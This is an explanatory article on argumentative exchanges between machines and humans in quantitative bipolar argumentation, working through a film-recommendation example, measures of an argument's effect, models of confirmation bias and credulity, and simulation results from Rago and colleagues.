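None of the five properties requires an argument to be true. Even if the machine's claim that many reviewers complained about the pacing is false, the exchange can still be connected and acyclic, and the false claim can serve as the con argument that represents the user's change of mind. Agents must contribute only relations from their private graphs, but those graphs may be wrong.

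The properties also don't require the arguments to be faithful to the model, meaning that they reflect how it reached its prediction. Suppose a streaming service's model ranks the film low because it is expensive to license, but the private graph that represents the model contains only the slow plot and the bad reviews. The user could accept those reasons, agree with the prediction and never learn about the licensing cost. Rago and colleagues assume that the machine's private graph is a suitable abstraction of the model, so faithfulness depends on how someone builds that graph before the exchange begins.

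The properties also don't cover whether the person understands the prediction better afterwards. An AX records her stance on e, and she can adopt the machine's stance without knowing which change to the film would have altered the prediction.

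## Choosing what to say: why the strongest argument can fail

The rules of an AX limit what an agent may contribute, but the agent can still choose among the permitted contributions. In the film example, the user has two arguments left after step 2: her friend found the film gripping (d), and the lead actor won an award for the role (f). She scores d at 0.6 and f at 0.5, but f is the one that would bring the machine into agreement with her.

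Rago and colleagues define three behaviours, or rules for choosing a contribution. All three start from the stances that the agents have shared. The agent with the higher stance argues for e, and the other argues against it. So a neutral machine argues for the film if the user is negative about it, and against the film if she is positive. The agents take turns, and the machine goes first. (The worked example departs from this order, since both agents contribute at step 1.)

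### Three rules for choosing

A shallow agent considers only arguments that bear directly on e. If it argues for e, it takes the supporters of e that aren't yet in the exchange graph, ranks them by their strength in its private graph, and contributes the strongest ones all at once, up to a fixed maximum. If it argues against e, it does the same with attackers. This resembles a one-shot explanation, which lists the most important features and then stops. In the film example, the machine has only one direct attacker of e, the slow plot (a), and the user has only one direct supporter, the good acting (b). After contributing these, two shallow agents would have nothing to add. The machine would still be at 0.336 and the user at 0.712, and neither would have mentioned the reviewers, the friend or the award.

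A greedy agent contributes one relation per turn, but it can also respond to arguments further from e. If it argues for e, it can support e or any pro argument in the exchange graph, or attack any con argument. If it argues against e, it can attack e or any pro argument, or support any con argument. It chooses the relation whose new argument is strongest in its private graph. If two are equally strong, it chooses the one closer to e. For instance, if the machine opens with a, the user can reply with b or d, which both have a strength of 0.6 for her. A greedy user would choose b, because it bears directly on e.

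A counterfactual agent also contributes one relation per turn, but it ranks candidates by how far they would move e:

1. It takes the exchange graph, fills in its own base scores and computes e with its own semantics.
2. It adds one candidate and computes e again. The difference is the candidate's perceived effect.
3. It repeats this for every candidate and contributes the one that raises e most, or lowers it most if the agent argues against e.

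A counterfactual agent passes if no candidate moves e in the right direction. A greedy agent doesn't check this, and an argument can be both pro and con. In the earlier example of the film full of jokes, the jokes counted against the film but also weakened the complaint that its subject was too grim. With all of this in the exchange graph, a greedy agent arguing for the film could mention that the trailer is mostly jokes. At full strength, that argument would lower e from 0.48 to 0.4. A counterfactual agent with the same base scores would detect the drop and pass.

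The definition of perceived effect covers only arguments that are new to the exchange graph, so a counterfactual agent can't consider a second relation from an argument it has already mentioned. The estimate also includes every relation between the new argument and the exchange graph, although the agent contributes only one. Suppose the user thinks the film's long close-ups show off the acting but slow the plot. Her estimate would include both effects, even if she planned to mention only the first.

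Proposition 5 states that greedy behaviour coincides with shallow behaviour limited to one contribution if every argument in both private graphs bears on e only directly, not through other arguments. In that case, both agents choose among the same direct supporters or attackers and rank them by strength, and distance from e can't break a tie since all the distances are equal. However, a greedy agent may pass even when it has a suitable argument, whereas a shallow agent must contribute one, so the two match only when the greedy agent contributes something.

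Under DF-QuAD, a counterfactual agent could make the same choice in such a graph. When all arguments directly support or attack e, a stronger supporter always raises e by at least as much as a weaker one. The strongest argument can then be the wrong choice only if the listener already knows it or scores the arguments differently from the speaker.

### The friend and the award

At step 3 of the film example, the exchange graph contains e, a, b and the reviewers' complaints (c), which support a. The machine's score for e is 0.336. Suppose that when the machine learns an argument, it gives that argument the same base score as the user does.

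A greedy user contributes d, her strongest argument. The machine's argument a now has an attacker and a supporter of strength 0.6 each, so its strength falls from 0.92 back to its base score of 0.8. The attack on e exceeds the support by 0.4, so the strength of e is 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42. The machine's stance is still negative.

A counterfactual user compares d and f before she contributes anything. With her base scores, the exchange graph gives a strength of 0.84 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.216 for e. Her private score for e is much higher, at 0.648, because her private graph also contains the friend and the award. Adding d lowers a to 0.48 and raises e to 0.432, a perceived effect of 0.216. Adding f raises b to 0.6 and e to 0.456, a perceived effect of 0.24, so she contributes f. For the machine, b then rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so the attack on e exceeds the support by only 0.22. The machine's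 score for e is now 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.546, and the exchange is resolved.

### Why the weaker argument works

One cause is the position of each argument in the graph. The machine's a has a high base score, 0.8, so the complaints could raise it by only 0.12. The only effect of d is to cancel the complaints, which lowers a by the same 0.12 and raises e by 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084. The machine's b has a base score of 0.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum. The award closes half of that gap, so b rises by 0.3 and e by 0.21.

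The best choice also depends on which arguments the machine already has. If it didn't have the reviewers' complaints, the friend's opinion (d) would be a better choice than the award (f). The friend's opinion would lower a to 0.32 and raise e from 0.42 to 0.724, while the award would raise e only to 0.63. The complaints also change the user's own estimates. After step 1, she would have expected an effect of 0.288 from d and 0.24 from f. The machine's contribution at step 2 changed her best reply without changing her stance.

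The last cause is the base score the machine gives to each new argument. The machine's e can exceed 0.5 only if the attack on e exceeds the support by less than two sevenths, or about 0.286.

- If the user contributes d, b stays at 0.4, so a must fall below about 0.686. Once d's base score x is above 0.6, the strength of a is 0.8 − 0.8(x − 0.6). The machine therefore has to give d more than about 0.74.
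- If she contributes f, a stays at 0.92, so b must rise above about 0.634. With a base score of y for f, the strength of b is 0.4 + 0.6y. The machine therefore has to give f more than about 0.39.

If the machine gave both arguments the same base score, any value between these two thresholds would make f succeed and d fail. But a machine that weighted friends more heavily than awards could give d a base score of 0.8 and f one of 0.3. Then the greedy user's argument, d, would raise e to 0.532 and resolve the conflict, while the counterfactual user's argument, f, would raise e only to 0.462.

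### When the counterfactual agent is wrong

A counterfactual agent uses its own base scores because it can't see the listener's. In the example, this makes the user greatly overestimate d's effect on the machine (0.216, against an actual 0.084). Her estimate for f is closer (0.24, against an actual 0.21). She correctly chooses f, but her estimates for the two arguments differ by only 0.024.

A slightly lower opinion of film reviewers would mislead her. Suppose she gives their complaints a base score of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and everything else stays the same. On the exchange graph, her a is then 0.82 and her e is 0.228. Adding d lowers a to 0.4 and raises e to 0.48. This effect of 0.252 on e is larger than the effect of f, which is still 0.24, so she contributes d. But the machine still gives the complaints 0.6, so its e only reaches 0.42 and the conflict continues. She underestimated how much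 the complaints affect the machine's evaluation because she gives them so little weight in her own.

The agent also can't tell what the listener already knows. At step 1, the machine would predict that the slow plot lowers e from 0.7 to 0.14, since only e is in the exchange graph. But the slow plot has no effect on the user, because she already knew about it.

Looking only one contribution ahead causes a different problem. Suppose the user believes that the ending is superb, but only because a critic who disliked the rest of the film praised it. In her private graph, the claim about the ending supports e and has a base score of 0, and the critic's praise supports the claim with a base score of 0.9. The claim therefore has a strength of 0.9, so a greedy user would contribute it first and could then add the critic's praise. A counterfactual user would test the claim without the praise, find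 that the claim has no effect, and never contribute it. She couldn't start with the praise either, because it leads to e only through the claim.

These errors arise partly because agents in an AX evaluate arguments privately. In the model of Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, by contrast, an agent can calculate in advance how a contribution will change the public score. Rago and colleagues found in simulations that only about half of a counterfactual machine's contributions were the most effective available. They suggest that a machine could model its listener, but leave this to future work.

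### Other measures of an argument's effect

Perceived effect is one of several ways to measure how much one argument contributes to the strength of another. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* compares four:

- Removal compares the claim's strength with and without the argument.
- Intrinsic removal does the same, but first cuts the attacks and supports that the argument receives, so that only its own base score counts.
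- The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the change the argument makes when it joins each possible subset of the other arguments.
- The gradient is the rate at which the claim's strength changes as the argument's base score changes slightly.

Perceived effect amounts to the removal measure on the exchange graph with the candidate added. If the user applied the measures to her whole private graph after step 2 instead, they would not all favour the same argument:

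| Measure | Friend (d) | Award (f) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (greedy) | 0.6 | 0.5 | d |
| Perceived effect (counterfactual) | 0.216 | 0.24 | f |
| Removal | 0.192 | 0.216 | f |
| Shapley value | 0.112 | 0.099 | d |
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.32 | tie |
| Actual effect on the machine | 0.084 | 0.21 | f |

(Intrinsic removal gives the same values as removal here, because no argument bears on d or f.)

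The Shapley value favours d partly because it includes graphs without the reviewers' complaints, where d has more effect. But the machine has already raised those complaints, so those graphs no longer describe the conversation. The gradient gives a tie because it measures what would happen if the user trusted her friend or the award slightly more. Her base scores for these arguments are already fixed, though, and she has to decide which argument to contribute.

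Removal and the gradient can even give opposite answers about whether an argument helps or hurts. Suppose the argument "it's a musical" supports one reason to watch a film (the songs) and two reasons not to (the length and the thin plot). The three reasons each have a base score of 0, e has 0.5, and the musical argument has 0.6. Each reason then has a strength of 0.6, the two reasons against combine to 0.84, and e has a strength of 0.38. Without the musical argument, e would be 0.5, so the argument counts against the film by the removal measure. But raising the argument's base score to 0.7 would raise e to 0.395, so it counts in favour by the gradient. The contribution functions paper uses a similar case to show that no measure can always match both tests.

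The paper's wider comparison covers five semantics. Every measure except intrinsic removal satisfies a principle that the others fail. Only removal always agrees with the effect of taking the argument away, and only the gradient always agrees with the effect of a small change in base score. Only the Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the claim's base score and its strength. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) also uses formal principles to compare a new measure based on Shapley values with a refinement of an older one. Removal is the natural choice for an agent deciding whether to add an argument, although it still needs the right graph.

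*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's choice of arguments would depend on the graph it uses to measure them. Under the quadratic energy semantics (QEM), two arguments together strengthen a claim, but either alone would strengthen it more. The removal measure therefore counts each one against the claim when both are present. An agent that measured them on its full private graph would conclude that both were harmful and contribute neither. On an exchange graph that contained neither, the same measure would show that adding either one helps, so the agent would contribute one and then hold back the other. This would persuade effectively, but the listener would get only one of the two relevant arguments.

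Their paper also gives an example in which several aspects of a peer review affect the recommendation to accept or reject a paper. Removal and the Shapley value both rank the pair "novelty and impact" third among the contributors. A version of the gradient for sets ranks the pair joint first, because it counts only the member with the largest local effect and leaves out the harm done by the other.

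### Starting from the outcome

The thresholds of 0.74 and 0.39 instead show which base scores would produce the result the user wants. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) study the general problem in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*. They start from a desired ordering of strengths and search for changes to the base scores of selected arguments that would produce it, preferring small total changes. The film example fits this format if we add a dummy argument with a strength of 0.5 and require e to rank above it. If the user has contributed d and only its base score can change, the solution is to raise that score from 0.6 to just over 0.74.

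In an AX, the user can't change the machine's base score for d, but she could strengthen d by adding an argument that supports it. Suppose she also knew that her friend usually shares her taste in films. If the machine gave this argument a base score above about 0.36, d would pass the threshold and the machine's stance would change. The friend's opinion could therefore still work, but it would take two turns, while the award takes one.

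Kampik and colleagues often find such changes in small layered graphs, but some orderings can't be achieved by changing only the permitted arguments. Their method also requires the full graph, so the user couldn't apply it to the machine. The machine could apply it to itself to identify what would change its stance, but it couldn't share the result with her in an AX, where agents can share only relations and their stances on e.

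The best argument can also depend on which alternative the listener has in mind. Someone who asks why a model rated a defendant as medium risk may want to know why the rating wasn't low. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, measure an argument's effect on the gap between two claims by subtracting its effect on one from its effect on the other. They tested this on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their assessed risk of reoffending. They had deliberately made the network racially biased by relabelling many Black defendants as higher risk.

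For one Black defendant, changing only the race in the input changed the prediction from "medium" to "low". Yet of the eight features, race had the smallest effect on the strength of "medium" (−0.0175), so a machine that chose its reasons by that measure alone would mention race last. Race had the largest effect on the gap between "medium" and "low" (0.2764). Across 141 such defendants, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 to 2.62 when the researchers ranked features by their effect on this gap instead.

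## Human cognitive biases and how the model represents them

In the film example, whether the reviewers' complaints (c) changed the user's mind depended on the base score she gave them. Rago and colleagues use base scores to model human bias. In their simulations, the human gives each learnt argument a random base score. In some runs, the researchers then subtract a constant between 0.1 and 0.4 to represent confirmation bias, the tendency to look favourably on evidence for what one already believes.

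### A fixed discount

The user's stance on the film turns negative once c has a base score above about 0.56. Her score for the complaints before the discount would therefore have to be above about 0.76 with an offset of 0.2, and above about 0.96 with an offset of 0.4. If that score is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the complaints change her mind 44% of the time with no offset, 24% with an offset of 0.2, and 4% with an offset of 0.4. Larger offsets also leave more conflicts unresolved in the simulations.

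Subtraction reduces weak arguments proportionally more than strong ones. With an offset of 0.2, an argument that should have a score of 0.9 drops to 0.7, while one that should have 0.2 drops to 0. But subtraction cannot make an argument backfire. At worst, the complaints get a base score of 0 and the user stays at 0.712.

The offset also applies only to learnt arguments. Suppose she thinks the complaints (c) deserve 0.7. Without any bias, her score for e would be 0.468 and she would change sides. With an offset of 0.2, she scores c at 0.5, her score for e is 0.528, and she keeps her positive stance. She would also reach 0.528 if she scored c at 0.7 but raised her score for her friend's opinion (d) from 0.6 to 0.8. People do defend their views by giving more weight to reasons they already had, but an AX rules this out because the base scores of known arguments never change.

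### Confirmation bias or distrust of machines

Confirmation bias depends on which side an argument favours, but the model's offset does not. This difference doesn't matter in these exchanges because the machine argues against the user's stance while the two disagree, so nearly everything the user learns from it is unwelcome. A user who discounts unwelcome arguments will therefore behave in the same way as one who discounts anything a machine tells her.

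To tell the two kinds of user apart, the machine would have to concede something, such as that the film has a good soundtrack. Suppose this is new to the user, and she thinks it deserves 0.3 as a support for e. The machine then mentions the complaints, which this time she thinks deserve the full 1. With an offset of 0.2, both kinds of user give the complaints 0.8, which puts the slow plot (a) at 0.84.

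- The user with confirmation bias welcomes the soundtrack and leaves it at 0.3. The support for e comes to 0.72, and her e is 0.528.
- The user who distrusts machines cuts the soundtrack to 0.1 as well. The support comes to 0.64, and her e is 0.48.

So the distrustful user changes sides, but the biased user doesn't. None of the three behaviours from the previous section involves deliberately making such a concession, so the simulations can't distinguish between the two explanations. The problem is clearer with a neutral user, who has no view to confirm, because the offset would still lower the score of every argument she heard.

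A constant also leaves out what makes the bias stronger or weaker, so the model gives the same offset to a user who scores e at 0.51 and one who scores it at 0.99. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 1998 review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, which Rago and colleagues cite for their definition of the bias. Nickerson described a largely unintentional habit that affects how people search for information, interpret ambiguous evidence and remember things. It is stronger when they are firmly committed to a belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when they find the source credible, and when they want a particular conclusion to be true.

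An offset can't represent the biased interpretation that Nickerson describes, because this bias changes which side an argument supports as well as how strongly it does so. The free exchanges of Kori and colleagues can represent it, since they let an agent learn another agent's attack as a support. In their example, one agent objects to a pizzeria because it puts pineapple on the pizza, and the other, who likes pineapple, takes this as a reason to go. The two agents differ in taste rather than bias, but the same mechanism could represent a user who hears that the plot is slow and concludes that the film must be thoughtful. The machine's argument would then move her further from the machine's position. However, agents in these exchanges have no base scores, so they can't also give an argument less weight.

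### Ignoring an argument instead of discounting it

Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues model the bias one step earlier, in whether an agent learns an argument. After each round of a debate, an agent learns each new argument with a certain probability if it favours her opinion, and with an equal or lower probability if it goes against it. In their example, a stubborn agent learns favourable arguments with a probability of 0.3 and unfavourable ones with 0.1, while an open-minded agent learns them with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

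Carried over to the film example, this rule gives different results from the offset. Take a group of users who are like the one in the example and who learn unfavourable arguments with a probability of 0.3:

| What the complaints deserve | With an offset of 0.2 | With a 0.3 chance of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | everyone changes sides (e = 0.468) | 30% change sides (e = 0.444), the rest stay at 0.712 |
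| 0.7 | nobody changes sides (e = 0.528) | 30% change sides (e = 0.468), the rest stay at 0.712 |

Under the offset, the user accepts an argument if and only if its quality reaches a threshold. Under the learning rule, an argument's quality doesn't affect whether the user learns it, so a machine with several arguments benefits from continuing to present them. If it has five and the user learns each one independently, the chance that she learns at least one is 83%.

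The two rules also differ in what can happen after a rejection. A user with an offset might give the complaints a base score of 0 but still keep them in her private graph. If the machine adds that they come from critics she usually agrees with, and this is worth 0.7 to her after the discount, the complaints rise to 0.7 and she changes sides. If a user never learnt the complaints, the second argument can't strengthen them. Which rule is more realistic probably depends on the setting. People scroll past arguments on a debating site, but someone who has asked a machine to explain itself has probably at least read the answer.

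The learning rule does distinguish welcome arguments from unwelcome ones, but it relies on the public score, which an AX lacks. An argument is favourable if it brought that score closer to the agent's opinion. Learning a favourable argument can still make the agent's opinion more extreme. In the semantics that Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues use, a claim's strength is 1 divided by 1 plus the total strength of its attackers. Suppose an agent knows one attacker of the issue and so scores it at 0.5, while the public score is 0.67 because somebody has countered that attacker with a reply she didn't learn. A new attack lowers the public score to 0.4, which is closer to her 0.5, so the attack counts as favourable. If she learns it, her own score drops to 0.33. This is a familiar worry about confirmation bias, and the offset can't produce it, because the machine in these simulations doesn't try to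 give the user reasons for what she already thinks.

Neither paper measures how much the form of the bias matters. In the simulations where Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues varied learning, the probability for unfavourable arguments was always 0.1 lower than that for favourable arguments, with a minimum of 0. Their finding that opinions end up closer together when agents learn more is therefore about openness in general, not the strength of the bias.

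### How people respond when an AI disagrees

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a single turn of an exchange. They gave 81 people eight short descriptions of patients' symptoms each. For each description, participants chose one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation, presented as coming from an AI, with two or three sentences of reasons, and decided again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that half confirmed the participant's choice and half contradicted it.

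Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted it, compared with 1.2% where the AI confirmed it. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after a confirmation but fell by only 0.09 after a contradiction. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction, averaging 6.0 seconds compared with 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

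The paper argues that deference to the AI could explain the changed diagnoses, but that the lopsided confidence points to confirmation bias. The second inference is uncertain, because someone without bias can show the same pattern. Suppose she thinks diagnosis A is 50% likely and B and C 25% each, and that the AI names the right diagnosis 60% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If the AI says A, she should now think A is 75% likely. If it says B, she should think B is 50% likely and A 33%, so she switches to B with the same confidence she had in A. She has weighed both answers correctly, but her confidence rises only when the AI agrees with her.

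Participants who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points, still much less than the 0.96 that others gained from agreement. This gap is harder to explain away, although the AI had failed to convince these participants, and they may have trusted it less. The participants were also mostly young, came largely from the researchers' networks, and were judging imaginary patients, so they had little reason to stick to a first guess.

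The 45.7% is harder to reconcile with the offset, which makes the simulated human harder to persuade, while these participants gave up their own answer almost half the time after reading a few sentences. To represent them, a model might have to add to the base scores of the machine's arguments instead of subtracting from them. Even that would be incomplete, since a participant could follow the recommendation without caring about the reasons. In an AX, the machine shares its stance, but the stance has no effect on the user's score. A designer could represent deference with an extra argument, "the machine predicts you won't enjoy it", which attacks e. At the start of the film example, the user would have to give this argument about 0.66 for it to change her mind on its own. A user might give it less if she knows her own taste in films, and more if she is guessing at a diagnosis.

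Researchers had raised concerns about both tendencies before these experiments. Rago and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Astrid Bertrand and colleagues of how cognitive biases affect decisions people make with AI explanations. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the remedies for confirmation bias that the review covers, including showing arguments for the alternatives, delaying the system's prediction, and giving uncertainty estimates. The researchers then tested showing arguments for the alternatives.

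In one study, 192 people answered difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half read its arguments for both answers before talking to it freely, and the other half went straight to the conversation. Reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants checked the model's longer answers through online research, some with guidance the model had written. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the incorrect ones.

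The first result gives some support to the requirement that an unresolved exchange contain arguments on both sides, at least where the machine is mistaken. The second suggests that a longer exchange is not necessarily better. Similarly, when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found that people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This may be because people answered at once when they knew the answer and kept talking when they didn't, in which case the extra turns were a result of difficulty rather than its cause.

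In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate, and made half of their judgements under time pressure. According to a later summary by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the study, an AI estimate that matched a pathologist's own mistaken one reinforced the mistake, though less so under time pressure. An AX starts only if the two sides disagree, so if the machine and the human make the same error, neither gives reasons and the error goes unquestioned.

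Time can have the opposite effect when the AI is wrong and the person has a chance to notice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, in which participants rejected incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10. The AX doesn't model elapsed time, so it could represent anchoring only through base scores, for example if the user gave more weight to whatever she heard first.

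Another cited experiment suggests that subtraction may be the wrong operation. Participants saw a partner's judgement and could then adjust their bet on their own judgement. They considered the strength of the partner's opinion when it agreed with theirs, but not when it disagreed. Subtracting an offset preserves the difference in score between a strong objection and a weak one, at least until the weak one reaches 0. If people treat all objections alike, a better model would give every unwelcome argument the same base score. A machine would then gain nothing by looking for a more convincing argument, though it could still choose one with a better position in the graph. The partners in that experiment were people, so the result may not carry over to machines.

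### Do people combine arguments as the semantics predicts?

The model also assumes that the user combines her arguments by some gradual semantics. This is a separate psychological claim from those about the base score of a single argument, and Rago and colleagues don't test it. They assign each simulated agent one of four semantics at random, to reflect the different ways in which people and machines might evaluate arguments. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues describe their work as normative and explicitly make no claim about how people reason in practice.

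*Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (2018) cites a 2014 experiment in which Federico Cerutti, Nava Tintarev and Nir Oren tested formal arguments and preferences, presented in natural language, on people. To test DF-QuAD in particular, researchers would have to ask people how convincing they find each argument alone, show them how the arguments affect each other, and compare their final verdict with the one DF-QuAD computes.

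Undisclosed knowledge makes such a test difficult. Suppose a researcher asks the user in the film example for her base scores after step 2 and applies DF-QuAD to the exchange graph. The prediction for e is 0.216, but the user reports 0.648. The researcher might conclude that she doesn't reason by DF-QuAD, when she follows it exactly but also counts two arguments she hasn't shared. Polberg and Hunter's participants also drew on private knowledge. A fair test would need either topics that people know nothing about beforehand or a way to elicit all their relevant knowledge first.

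Research on how people combine opinions offers indirect evidence. In a study that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues summarise, people were confident in a consensus even when the agreeing opinions were redundant, and they discounted independent opinions that conflicted with one another. DF-QuAD loosely matches how people treated conflicting opinions, because attackers and supporters cancel out. It cannot properly represent their confidence in redundant opinions, because it discounts a second supporter equally whether or not that supporter repeats the first. QEM and REB do not apply this discount, so they come closer to what these participants seem to have done. This evidence is suggestive at most, because opinions are not arguments in a graph.

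### Machines that ignore people and machines that believe them

The machine also has to choose base scores for what it learns, and here Rago and colleagues use something simpler than a random draw. The machine gives every argument it learns from the human the same constant score. They describe a machine with a constant of 0 as unable to learn, one with a constant of 1 as credulous, and anything in between as partially sceptical. At step 3 of the film example, the machine's e stands at 0.336 and the user can contribute either her friend's opinion (d) or the award (f). The constant decides what happens:

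| Machine's constant | e if she contributes d | e if she contributes f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.546 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.724 |

Three propositions in the paper's supplement describe these cases for agents that use DF-QuAD. Proposition 7 covers the first row. A learnt argument with a base score of 0 does not change the strength of any other argument if nothing attacks or supports it.

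The condition that nothing supports the argument matters, because a machine with a constant of 0 can still learn from an argument that has support. Suppose the user contributes her friend's opinion (d) and then adds that the good acting (b) supports it, since strong performances would help to explain why her friend was gripped. The machine gives d a base score of 0, but it already scores the acting at 0.4. If it accepts the new relation, d rises to 0.4, the slow plot drops from 0.92 to 0.84, and e rises from 0.336 to 0.392. The scores change because the user has pointed out a consequence of a fact the machine already accepted, even though she has not added any new fact that it accepts.

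By Proposition 8, if every base score in the private graph, including the new argument's, is strictly between 0 and 1, the new argument changes the strength of every argument that it reaches by exactly one path. So if a partially sceptical machine's other base scores are also strictly between 0 and 1, an argument from the human with a single path to e always changes the strength the machine gives e, at least slightly. The change may be too small to alter the machine's stance, as with d in the second row of the table. If the argument has several paths to e, their effects can cancel out. The user's remark about long close-ups would have several paths, since these show off the acting but slow the plot.

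Proposition 9 is about credulity. Suppose a machine learns an argument with a base score of 1 that nothing attacks or supports. If this argument attacks a claim that has no supporters, the claim's strength falls to 0. If the claim has supporters but none of them has a strength of 1, its strength ends up below its base score. Support works the same way in reverse, so a claim with no attackers rises to 1. (The results about base scores need a small exception, since a claim with a base score of 0 can't fall below it and one with a base score of 1 can't rise above it.)

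A credulous machine is dangerous. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, and its private graph gives this prediction a high base score but contains no arguments that support it. If the applicant replies that she expects a pay rise, the credulous machine reduces its prediction to 0. She may hardly believe in the pay rise herself, but the machine can't take her doubts into account because her base scores are private.

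Rago and colleagues suggest that a designer might set low base scores for people who lack the relevant expertise and high ones for people who have it, such as someone debugging the model. They leave this out of their simulations and call the constant base score restrictive. The constant also ignores what the person contributes, so an applicant who mentions a signed contract gets the same base score as one who mentions a hunch.

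## The simulations: which behaviours resolve the most conflicts

Rago and colleagues compared their three behaviours in simulated disagreements between a machine and a human. Programs played both sides, and the arguments had scores and positions in a graph but no content. The researchers simulated 1,000 disagreements in each of 15 settings.

### Building a random disagreement

Each run began with a "universal" BAF of 30 arguments, which supplied both agents with everything they knew. The program worked as follows:

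1. It arranged the arguments in a tree with e at the root, where up to six arguments could bear directly on any other.
2. It gave every argument except e a 50% chance of a second link, to a random argument earlier in the tree. Some arguments could therefore reach e by several paths.
3. It made a random half of the links attacks and the rest supports.
4. For each agent, it walked through the universal graph at random until it had collected 15 arguments, a method that comes from Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues.
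5. It gave each agent random base scores and one of four semantics (QuAD, DF-QuAD, REB or QEM).
6. It repeated the process until the two agents had different stances on e.

These choices affect the results. Two random selections of 15 arguments that both include e share about eight, so the human already knows roughly half of the machine's arguments. If the program picks each agent's semantics independently, the two agents use different semantics in three runs out of four. If the tree fills up level by level, only six of its links lead directly to e, which leaves about three direct arguments for each side, and the random walk may miss some of them.

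The machine always spoke first. In the first nine settings, the human never replied. In the other six, the human used the counterfactual behaviour, which picks the argument it expects to move e most. According to the paper, greedy humans, which pick their strongest argument, gave similar results.

### Four measures

- The resolution rate is the share of exchanges that end in agreement.
- The contribution rate is the average number of attacks and supports in the final exchange graph. It covers resolved exchanges only and includes both agents' contributions.
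- The machine's persuasion rate is the share of resolved exchanges that end on the machine's initial stance.
- The machine's contribution accuracy is the share of its contributions that were the best it could have made, meaning that nothing else it had left would have moved the human's score for e further in the machine's direction. The program computes this share for each exchange and averages it over all exchanges, resolved or not.

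### The results

Rago and colleagues had five hypotheses:

- H1: a shallow machine does better on resolution, contribution rate and accuracy if it may give more arguments at once.
- H2: it resolves fewer conflicts as the human's offset grows. (The offset is the amount the human subtracts from the base score of each learnt argument.)
- H3: a greedy machine facing a human who replies resolves more conflicts than a shallow machine facing a silent one.
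- H4: a greedy machine resolves more conflicts, with fewer contributions and less persuasion, as its constant c grows. (The constant is the base score it gives to whatever it learns.)
- H5: a counterfactual machine resolves more conflicts than a greedy one, and is more accurate.

| Test | Machine | c | Offset | Resolution rate | Contribution rate | Persuasion rate | Contribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
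| H1 | Shallow, up to 1 | – | 0 | 5.4% | 1.00 | 100% | 45.4% |
| H1 | Shallow, up to 2 | – | 0 | 9.6% | 1.96 | 100% | 51.9% |
| H1 | Shallow, up to 3 | – | 0 | 13.0% | 2.76 | 100% | 56.7% |
| H1 | Shallow, up to 4 | – | 0 | 13.9% | 3.22 | 100% | 58.1% |
| H1 | Shallow, up to 5 | – | 0 | 13.7% | 3.38 | 100% | 58.3% |
| H2 | Shallow, up to 4 | – | 0.1 | 11.2% | 3.26 | 100% | 57.6% |
| H2 | Shallow, up to 4 | – | 0.2 | 8.6% | 3.27 | 100% | 58.0% |
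| H2 | Shallow, up to 4 | – | 0.3 | 6.7% | 3.30 | 100% | 58.3% |
| H2 | Shallow, up to 4 | – | 0.4 | 5.3% | 3.38 | 100% | 58.5% |
| H3 | Greedy, up to 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 9.8% | 3.15 | 83.7% | 38.8% |
| H3 | Greedy, up to 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 11.9% | 3.88 | 79.0% | 37.1% |
| H3 | Greedy, no limit | 0 | 0.2 | 18.8% | 7.16 | 79.3% | 35.7% |
| H4 | Greedy, no limit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 42.2% | 6.73 | 31.5% | 37.5% |
| H4 | Greedy, no limit | 1 | 0.2 | 55.5% | 5.24 | 20.4% | 38.2% |
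| H5 | Counterfactual | 0.5 | 0.2 | 48.4% | 7.37 | 41.5% | 50.5% |

The paper concludes that the simulations at least partially confirmed all five. The main exception is that a shallow machine stops improving after three arguments.

### Where shallow machines stop

A shallow machine limited to one argument changes the human's mind in 5.4% of runs. Its persuasion rate is 100% because a silent human can't change the machine's mind, so every agreement comes from the human changing theirs. Allowing up to four arguments raises the resolution rate to 13.9%, and a fifth adds nothing. By then the machine has usually run out of direct arguments. Even with a limit of five, it used an average of only 3.38 in the exchanges it resolved.

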